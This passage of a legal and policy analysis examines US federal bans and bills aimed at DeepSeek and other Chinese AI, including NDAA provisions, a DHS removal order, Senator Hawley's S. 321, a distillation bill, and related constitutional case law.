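- An owner can get its AI off the list by certifying, with evidence, that no foreign adversary produced it. The council must agree.

Agency heads could make exceptions for research, testing, counterterrorism, counterintelligence and critical functions, but would have to notify OMB and Congress in writing.

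Unlike a ban on DeepSeek alone, a list could keep up with new Chinese developers. But the bill is weaker than its title suggests, because agencies must "review and consider" removal but don't have to remove anything. When Moolenaar welcomed the Homeland Security order against DeepSeek in October 2026, he said his bill would ban "all foreign adversary AI models from federal IT systems" (Select Committee on the CCP, *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems*, 2026). The Senate text doesn't go that far. PolicySoup's *No Adversarial AI Act* also summarizes the House version as a duty to consider removal.

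Another weakness of the Senate draft is that its list covers AI developed by a "foreign adversary", which the draft defines as a country. The draft uses a separate term, "foreign adversary entity", for companies based in such a country. DeepSeek could therefore argue that the list doesn't cover its models because a private company developed them, not China. A court would probably reject an argument that defeats the bill's purpose, but Congress could easily fix the wording.

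In August 2025 Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi tried to attach similar language to the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) for fiscal 2026, in the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–8*. The effort evidently failed, since Moolenaar was still calling the measure a bill more than a year later.

### What the fiscal 2026 defense law bans

President Trump signed the fiscal 2026 National Defense Authorization Act on December 18, 2025, according to Crowell & Moring's *The FY 2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2025). Two of the Act's sections deal with DeepSeek. AGORA, a database of AI laws, reproduces both.

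Section 1532 gave the Secretary of Defense 30 days to require the removal of "covered artificial intelligence" from all department systems and devices. The term includes any AI developed by DeepSeek, by High-Flyer, or by a company that High-Flyer owns, funds or supports, or in which it holds at least a 20% stake. AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1532* shows that the ban depends on who developed the AI, so it covers DeepSeek's open-weight models even when an American company hosts them. It is less clear whether a model still counts as DeepSeek's after another company has heavily retrained it.

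Contractors may not use DeepSeek's AI to perform Pentagon contracts either. The Secretary can waive these bans case by case for research, national security testing, military operations or critical functions.

The law is much less strict about other Chinese AI. It required the Secretary only to "consider" issuing guidance to remove models from companies based in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, or on certain government lists, if he found that the models posed a risk. The restriction on contractors applies to these models only if he issues that guidance. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* describes section 1532 as prohibiting systems from those countries along with DeepSeek's, but the enacted text makes only the DeepSeek and High-Flyer ban mandatory.

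Section 6604 covers the intelligence agencies and is closer to H.R. 1121. It gave the Director of National Intelligence 60 days to write standards for removing the DeepSeek application and its successors from national security systems, including those that contractors run. These systems handle classified information or support intelligence and military work, so the section generally leaves out routine systems such as payroll. AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 6604* does not mention High-Flyer or the underlying models.

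The Homeland Security order extended the federal bans to civilian agencies in 2026. Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026) gives the signed order's release date as July 24. Agencies had to remove DeepSeek products immediately or ask CISA for an exception within 60 days. Counted from July 24, that period ended about four weeks before the public notice appeared in October. The order cites the risk of data reaching China. It also warns that the models themselves may contain malware or other vulnerabilities, a concern that would apply to weights on an American server.

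H.R. 1121 would therefore add less than it would have in early 2025. It would still put the civilian ban in statute, so a later Secretary could not withdraw it. But the bill's reference to an "application" is narrower than the order, which also covers third-party products built with DeepSeek's models. If Congress wants to put the present policy into law, section 1532 is a better template.

### The fiscal 2027 bills and the House report

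The most obvious way to enact a wider ban is through the next NDAA. The House and Senate armed services committees both reported their versions on June 15, 2026. By mid-October the full House had passed its bill, while the Senate text was still the committee's version (Cooper and Burke, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*, 2026). AI, Taiwan and supply chains are among the main subjects of the China proposals in both chambers (The Star, *China competition looms large in 2027 US defence bill*, 2026). The existing Pentagon ban does not depend on the new bill, because section 1532 has no expiry date.

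In November 2026 the chairs of the House Homeland Security Committee and the select committee on China proposed going further by keeping Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026). They also want the government to help build American open-weight models that can compete on price.

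The chairs mainly argue that waiting will make Chinese AI more expensive to remove. They compare it to Huawei and ZTE equipment, which small phone carriers kept buying for years after a 2012 congressional warning because it was cheap and worked. Congress later funded a $5 billion program to replace that equipment. The chairs think models will be harder to remove, because a company can download one, adapt it, rename it and build it into a product without disclosing where it came from.

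The same difficulty would make the proposed restrictions hard to enforce. A contractor can remove the DeepSeek app from its phones fairly easily, but it may not know which model runs inside software it has bought from another company. The report's recommendations include a group headed "Know What Is Running", and a ban on contractors using DeepSeek would probably need some disclosure requirement to work.

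### Why these bans are easier to defend in court

When the government removes an app from its own computers, it is deciding what to buy and run, as any employer might. It does not need emergency powers to do this, so the exception to those powers for informational materials does not apply. Employees can still read and write what they like on their own devices.

In late 2023, courts treated a statewide ban on TikTok differently from a ban limited to government devices and networks. A federal judge blocked Montana's statewide ban, finding that it probably violated the First Amendment. Less than two weeks later, in *Coalition for Independent Technology Research v. Abbott*, a judge in Texas upheld that state's narrower ban, even though it applied to professors at public universities who wanted to study TikTok. The judge considered it a reasonable restriction on the state's own property that did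 not favor any viewpoint.

DeepSeek's best constitutional argument would be the one TikTok tried, that a law naming the company is a bill of attainder. *United States v. Lovett* (1946) gives some support for applying the attainder clause to the government's own spending. In that case, the Supreme Court struck down a law that cut off the salaries of three named federal employees whom a House committee had accused of subversion.

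The D.C. Circuit rejected this argument in *Kaspersky Lab v. DHS* in 2018. The Department of Homeland Security had ordered civilian agencies to remove the Russian company's antivirus software in September 2017, and Congress banned it across the government three months later. Kaspersky challenged both measures. The court assumed that the attainder clause protects corporations and accepted that Congress had singled Kaspersky out, but it held that the ban was not a punishment. Antivirus software has deep access to a computer, and Congress could reasonably fear that Russia would exploit it. Kaspersky lost only the federal government as a customer, which by Kaspersky's own account bought very little, and could still sell to everyone else.

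Kaspersky also argued that Congress had ignored other software with similar risks. The judges replied that Congress may deal with the most pressing threat first. They found no clear evidence that lawmakers had meant to punish the company. They dismissed the challenge to the department's order because the statute would keep Kaspersky out of federal systems even if the order were struck down. By the same logic, a statute covering the same products could make a challenge to the 2026 DeepSeek order pointless.

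The comparison with Kaspersky is strong for DeepSeek's app, which collects what officials type, and somewhat weaker for model weights on a government server. The November report recommends penalizing Chinese developers for copying American models. Members of Congress could weaken their case if they presented a device ban as a penalty for past copying, because that would look more like punishment than a ban to protect government data.

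An order under the supply-chain statute is also fairly secure. That 2018 law grew out of the department's action against Kaspersky (Mayer Brown, 2025), and a company can challenge an order in the D.C. Circuit. That court read the law broadly in September 2026, when it voted 2–1 to uphold the Pentagon's exclusion of the American AI company Anthropic, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech*. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer notes in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that a California court had found a parallel designation to be unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. The government therefore cannot choose its suppliers for any reason it likes, but DeepSeek would have trouble claiming similar retaliation because the order against it concerns data and security.

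### Contractors and private use

Contract clauses extend these bans to private companies. DHS's *FAR Class Deviation 25-23* places the TikTok ban and the rule against violating supply-chain orders in the same part of the contracting regulations. Under the supply-chain rule, contractors may not supply or use products covered by an applicable order when performing the contract.

A company could use DeepSeek for its private customers and another model for its federal work, but keeping the two apart takes effort, and some companies will find it simpler to drop DeepSeek altogether. Experts expect the Homeland Security order to influence the choices of software firms and cloud providers, according to The Star's *Washington's DeepSeek ban may deter US firms from adopting Chinese AI models* (2026).

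These federal-use bans do not apply to businesses without federal contracts. The House chairs' proposal for sensitive infrastructure would reach some of those businesses, including privately owned power companies. The government could not defend that restriction as a choice about its own purchases, because it would be regulating what software private companies use. It would need a law that allows it to do so.

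## Senator Hawley's bill to cut AI ties with China

On January 29, 2025, two days after alarm over DeepSeek sent American technology stocks tumbling, Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri introduced a bill that would restrict private dealings with Chinese AI. S. 321, the U.S. Senate's *Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act of 2025* (2025), names no company. It has three main prohibitions:

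- Section 3 bans the import of AI "technology or intellectual property" from China and its export to China. Both bans begin 180 days after enactment.
- Section 4 makes it a federal offense for Americans to do AI research in China or with Chinese organizations, or to pass them information about AI research.
- Section 5 bans Americans from knowingly holding a stake in certain Chinese companies, or lending to them, from one year after enactment. It covers a company that works on AI or sells products incorporating AI research, but only if the company also helps China put civilian technology to military use, helps develop surveillance, or is "implicated in human rights abuses".

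The bill has not advanced since the Senate referred it to the Judiciary Committee on the day Hawley introduced it. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2025) lists one Republican sponsor and no amendments, and in September 2026 the advocacy site Modern Action still listed the referral as the latest action.

### How much the definitions cover

The bill defines AI to include systems that learn from data and any "artificial or automated system, software, or process that uses computation" to make decisions, collect data or interact with people. The second category would include a spreadsheet, and Gupta and Reddie (2025) conclude in *The Hawley Act Threatens AI Innovation* that the definition covers all software in existence.

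"Technology" includes chips, hard drives, operating systems and cloud services made to run AI. "Intellectual property" includes patents, trade secrets, registered trademarks and anything under copyright. Section 3 applies to either if it "could be used to contribute to" AI capabilities. Read literally, this covers a Chinese textbook on linear algebra, and even a Chinese novel, since a developer could train a language model on it.

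An "entity of concern" is any university, laboratory or company organized under Chinese law. The term also covers companies with their headquarters or principal place of business in China, companies whose shares trade mainly on Chinese exchanges, and the Chinese government, Communist Party and army. This definition includes DeepSeek, but also every Chinese university, with or without military ties.

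The bill's research ban treats Hong Kong and Macau as part of China, but that definition applies only to the new chapter of the criminal code, so it is unclear whether the import ban covers those territories. The bill has no exceptions for security testing or academic study. Section 3's penalty clause mentions licenses, so the Commerce Department could perhaps permit some imports, but the bill sets no standard for doing so.

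### Downloading DeepSeek's weights

Suppose an American downloads DeepSeek's weights after the ban begins from Hugging Face, an American website where developers share AI models, and the file is on a server in the United States. Section 3 prohibits the download only if it counts as "importation", which the bill does not define.

The bill does define "export". It uses the definition in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which covers the "shipment or transmission" of an item out of the country. A defendant could argue that Congress included electronic transmissions in the export ban and deliberately left them out of the import ban.

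The nearest precedent is *ClearCorrect v. ITC*, a 2015 decision by the Federal Circuit, the appeals court for patent and trade cases. ClearCorrect made clear plastic braces. Its affiliate in Pakistan designed them as digital models and sent the files to Texas, where the company printed the braces. A competitor complained that this infringed its patents, and the International Trade Commission ordered ClearCorrect to stop importing the files. The court reversed the commission by two votes to one, holding that it had power only over "articles", meaning material things, and that a file sent over the internet is not one.

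*ClearCorrect* helps the downloader somewhat, but the court was interpreting the Tariff Act of 1930, and S. 321 does not use the word "articles". The items S. 321 does list include software, cloud services and trade secrets, which are rarely shipped as physical goods. A court would probably conclude that sending a file from a Chinese server to an American computer can be importation. Commerce would have 90 days to write regulations and could address the question in them, but since *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), courts no longer defer to an agency's reading just because a statute is ambiguous.

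Even on that broader reading, the person in the example probably hasn't imported anything. The weights entered the country when DeepSeek uploaded them, so the importer was DeepSeek, or possibly Hugging Face. S. 321 does not ban receiving, possessing or using an imported model. The general federal smuggling law punishes people who knowingly buy or receive illegal imports, but it applies to "merchandise", and prosecutors would again have to persuade a court that a file of numbers qualifies.

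If DeepSeek uploaded a model's weights before the ban began, nobody broke the law, and Americans could keep copying the file among themselves. The ban would mainly affect future models, because American websites would probably refuse to host them. Downloading a new model directly from a server in China would be the clearest violation.

The DeepSeek app is more exposed to the bill's restrictions than the weights are, because each update brings new Chinese software into the country and each question is sent to China. On a literal reading, an American who pastes an unpublished report into the chatbot is making a banned export, since the report is a copyrighted work that could help train a model.

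### The reports of 20 years in prison

Soon after Hawley introduced the bill, websites such as DigiAlps reported that Americans could face 20 years in jail or a $1 million fine for accessing Chinese AI models. Both figures come from the Export Control Reform Act, whose penalties Section 3 of the bill adopts by reference. That act allows a fine of up to $1 million, up to 20 years in prison for an individual, or both.

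The figures are therefore right for someone who willfully violates the import or export ban. In export cases, courts generally take "willfully" to mean that the defendant knew the conduct was unlawful. The reports wrongly applied these penalties to "accessing" a model, which the bill does not ban. Someone who imported a model by honest mistake would risk only a civil penalty, which requires no proof of intent.

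The penalties differ by section. The dollar limits for civil violations of sections 3 and 5 are those in the original statutes, and the government has since raised them for inflation.

| Conduct | State of mind | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Import or export (section 3), criminal | Willful | $1 million and, for an individual, 20 years in prison |
| Import or export (section 3), civil | None required | $300,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is larger |
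| Joint research or transfer of research information (section 4) | Intentional | $100 million for an organization, $1 million for an individual |
| Stakes and loans (section 5), criminal | Willful | $1 million and, for an individual, 20 years in prison |
| Stakes and loans (section 5), civil | Knowing | $250,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is larger |

Section 4 has no prison term, but a violator forfeits every federal contract, grant, license and public benefit, and cannot receive federal financial assistance for five years. The government can also sue for three times its losses, plus a civil fine equal to the criminal one. For a research university, losing federal grants could be worse than the fine. The bill also adds the offense to immigration law's list of "aggravated felonies", so a permanent resident convicted of working with a Chinese laboratory could face deportation.

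### The First Amendment

The Supreme Court established in *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965) that Americans have a constitutional right to receive publications from abroad, including from hostile countries. Congress had told the Post Office to hold foreign mail it considered "communist political propaganda" until the addressee returned a card asking for it. Corliss Lamont, a pamphlet publisher, sued after the Post Office held his copy of the *Peking Review*, a Chinese magazine. The justices ruled unanimously that even having to send in a card violated his rights.

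S. 321 would ban some publications. If "intellectual property" includes Chinese textbooks and novels, a court would almost certainly strike down that part of the import ban or interpret it narrowly.

Model weights are a harder case. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a law professor wanted to post encryption programs online despite export rules. A federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. But in *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), another appeals court upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs. It agreed that code is speech, but found that the order targeted what the program did, not any idea it expressed.

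People write source code and can read it, while automated training produces weights, so a judge could decide that weights are mostly a tool. But researchers study weights to learn how a model works, and a model contains a great deal of information that users can get by asking questions.

The government's best reply is that section 3 restricts products because of where they come from and what they do, regardless of the opinions they express. If a court agreed, it would apply intermediate scrutiny, which the TikTok law survived. The government could also cite *Teague v. Regional Commissioner of Customs* (1968), in which an appeals court upheld rules requiring a license to import publications from China and North Vietnam. The court distinguished *Lamont* because the rules were meant to keep American money from hostile governments and affected speech only incidentally.

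The argument about money going to China works for a paid service, and the TikTok ruling helps the government where an app sends data there. Neither applies to free model weights run on an American server, which send China no money or data, so the government would have to show some other danger. Even then, a ban with no exceptions for research would be hard to justify under intermediate scrutiny.

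### How far the bill avoids emergency powers

Because section 3 would be a direct prohibition by Congress, the President would not have to declare an emergency. The Berman amendment would not apply, since it limits only IEEPA. The Export Control Reform Act has a clause that preserves the same exceptions, but section 3 adopts only that act's penalties. Without these statutory exceptions, DeepSeek's users would have to rely on the Constitution to challenge the prohibition.

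Section 5, by contrast, lets the President use his IEEPA powers to enforce the investment ban, and it borrows IEEPA's penalties. Sanctions laws often waive IEEPA's requirement that the President first declare an emergency, but section 5 does not, so a defendant could argue that the requirement still applies. The Berman amendment would also still apply in principle, though it is unlikely to matter much for shares and loans.

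S. 321 is therefore only partly an alternative to emergency powers, but the part that could restrict DeepSeek's products does not depend on them. The fiscal 2026 defense law already does some of what section 5 would do, by limiting American investment in Chinese AI.

### The case for the bill and its critics

*Hawley Introduces Legislation to Decouple American AI Development from Communist China* (2025), from Senator Josh Hawley's office, gives his reasons for the bill. He said that "every dollar and gig of data that flows into Chinese AI" would eventually be used against the United States. He wanted to cut China off from "American ingenuity" and stop Americans from subsidizing its progress.

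This is a reasonable case against investing in Chinese AI companies or typing secrets into the DeepSeek app, but a weaker one against downloading free model weights, which transfers knowledge from China to the United States.

Gupta and Reddie accept that China's military use of AI is a legitimate concern, but think the bill would do more harm than good. Their main objection is that Americans and Chinese build much of the world's AI software together. Engineers at Chinese organizations have contributed to PyTorch, the most popular toolkit for building neural networks, and to vLLM, which runs language models efficiently. An American company that downloaded a new version of either might be importing Chinese technology, and would have trouble finding out, since even the federal government struggles to trace where its software comes from.

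Under the export ban, an American who publishes code for anyone to use would be exporting it whenever a Chinese company downloaded a copy. Large companies might be able to screen who downloads their code, but Gupta and Reddie doubt that startups and universities could. They point out that the government has long exempted basic research meant for publication from export controls.

They report that 19% of American AI publications have a Chinese coauthor, while 10% of Chinese ones have an American coauthor. Every joint paper counts toward both figures, so the gap mostly shows that China publishes more papers. It doesn't support their inference that Americans seek out Chinese partners more often than the reverse. The 19% is still a good indication of how much American research section 4 would disrupt.

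The bill would also threaten American companies' laboratories in China. Gupta and Reddie give the example of Microsoft Research Asia, which developed an influential method for analyzing images. Section 4 is the greater threat because it bans AI research anywhere in China, even when an American company owns the results. Gupta and Reddie blame section 5, but it covers only companies with military, surveillance or human rights problems.

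They also doubt that the government could enforce the bill. They describe the Justice and Commerce teams that would enforce it in places like Silicon Valley and Boston as "threadbare", and agencies lack people who understand AI. Enforcement would therefore be selective. Prosecutors could easily pursue a university with a public record of joint papers, but would rarely learn about an individual who downloaded a model at home.

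### The narrower bill on copying American models

A later bill would punish Chinese developers for how they build their models without restricting ordinary research and trade. Representatives Bill Huizenga and John Moolenaar introduced H.R. 8283, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), on April 15, 2026. It targets unauthorized distillation, in which a developer sends large numbers of questions to a rival's model and trains its own model on the answers. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of this in early 2025.

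FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that endorsed the bill, argues that distillation lets China get around American controls on AI chips, because copying a model is cheaper than training one from scratch. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 43–0 after a markup on April 22, according to IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks*.

Huizenga also submitted the text as an amendment to the defense bill for fiscal 2027. The House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026) would give the Commerce Department 180 days to identify foreign companies that had extracted capabilities from closed American models. Commerce would publish their names. A government committee would then vote on whether to add them to the Entity List, and the President could freeze their American property under IEEPA.

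The amendment treats extraction as an attack if the developer uses false accounts, evades access controls or breaks terms of service that forbid training on a model's answers. Maldonado (2026), in *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law*, supports the aim but wants changes so that the bill does not discourage legitimate research. The June text exempts training that the model's owner allows, but it covers any foreign offender, so a European researcher who broke an American company's terms of service could end up on the public list.

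The effect on DeepSeek is uncertain. Commerce could name the company for past copying, but the required Entity List vote covers only attacks after Commerce finishes its assessment. The vote is due within 210 days of enactment, so if Commerce used its full 180 days, the committee would have about a month of new conduct to consider.

The Entity List controls only exports, so a listing would not stop Americans from downloading DeepSeek's models. A freeze under IEEPA might go further, but it would face the same disputes over the Berman amendment and over whether DeepSeek has a property interest in copies that others run.

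The amendment apparently never reached a vote in the full House. The House Rules Committee allowed only amendments it had selected, and the House Republican Cloakroom's *H.R. 8800*, which lists those debated on the floor, shows just one from Huizenga, on sharing missile technology with Australia and Britain. In mid-November 2026, *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) still urged Congress to pass the bill.
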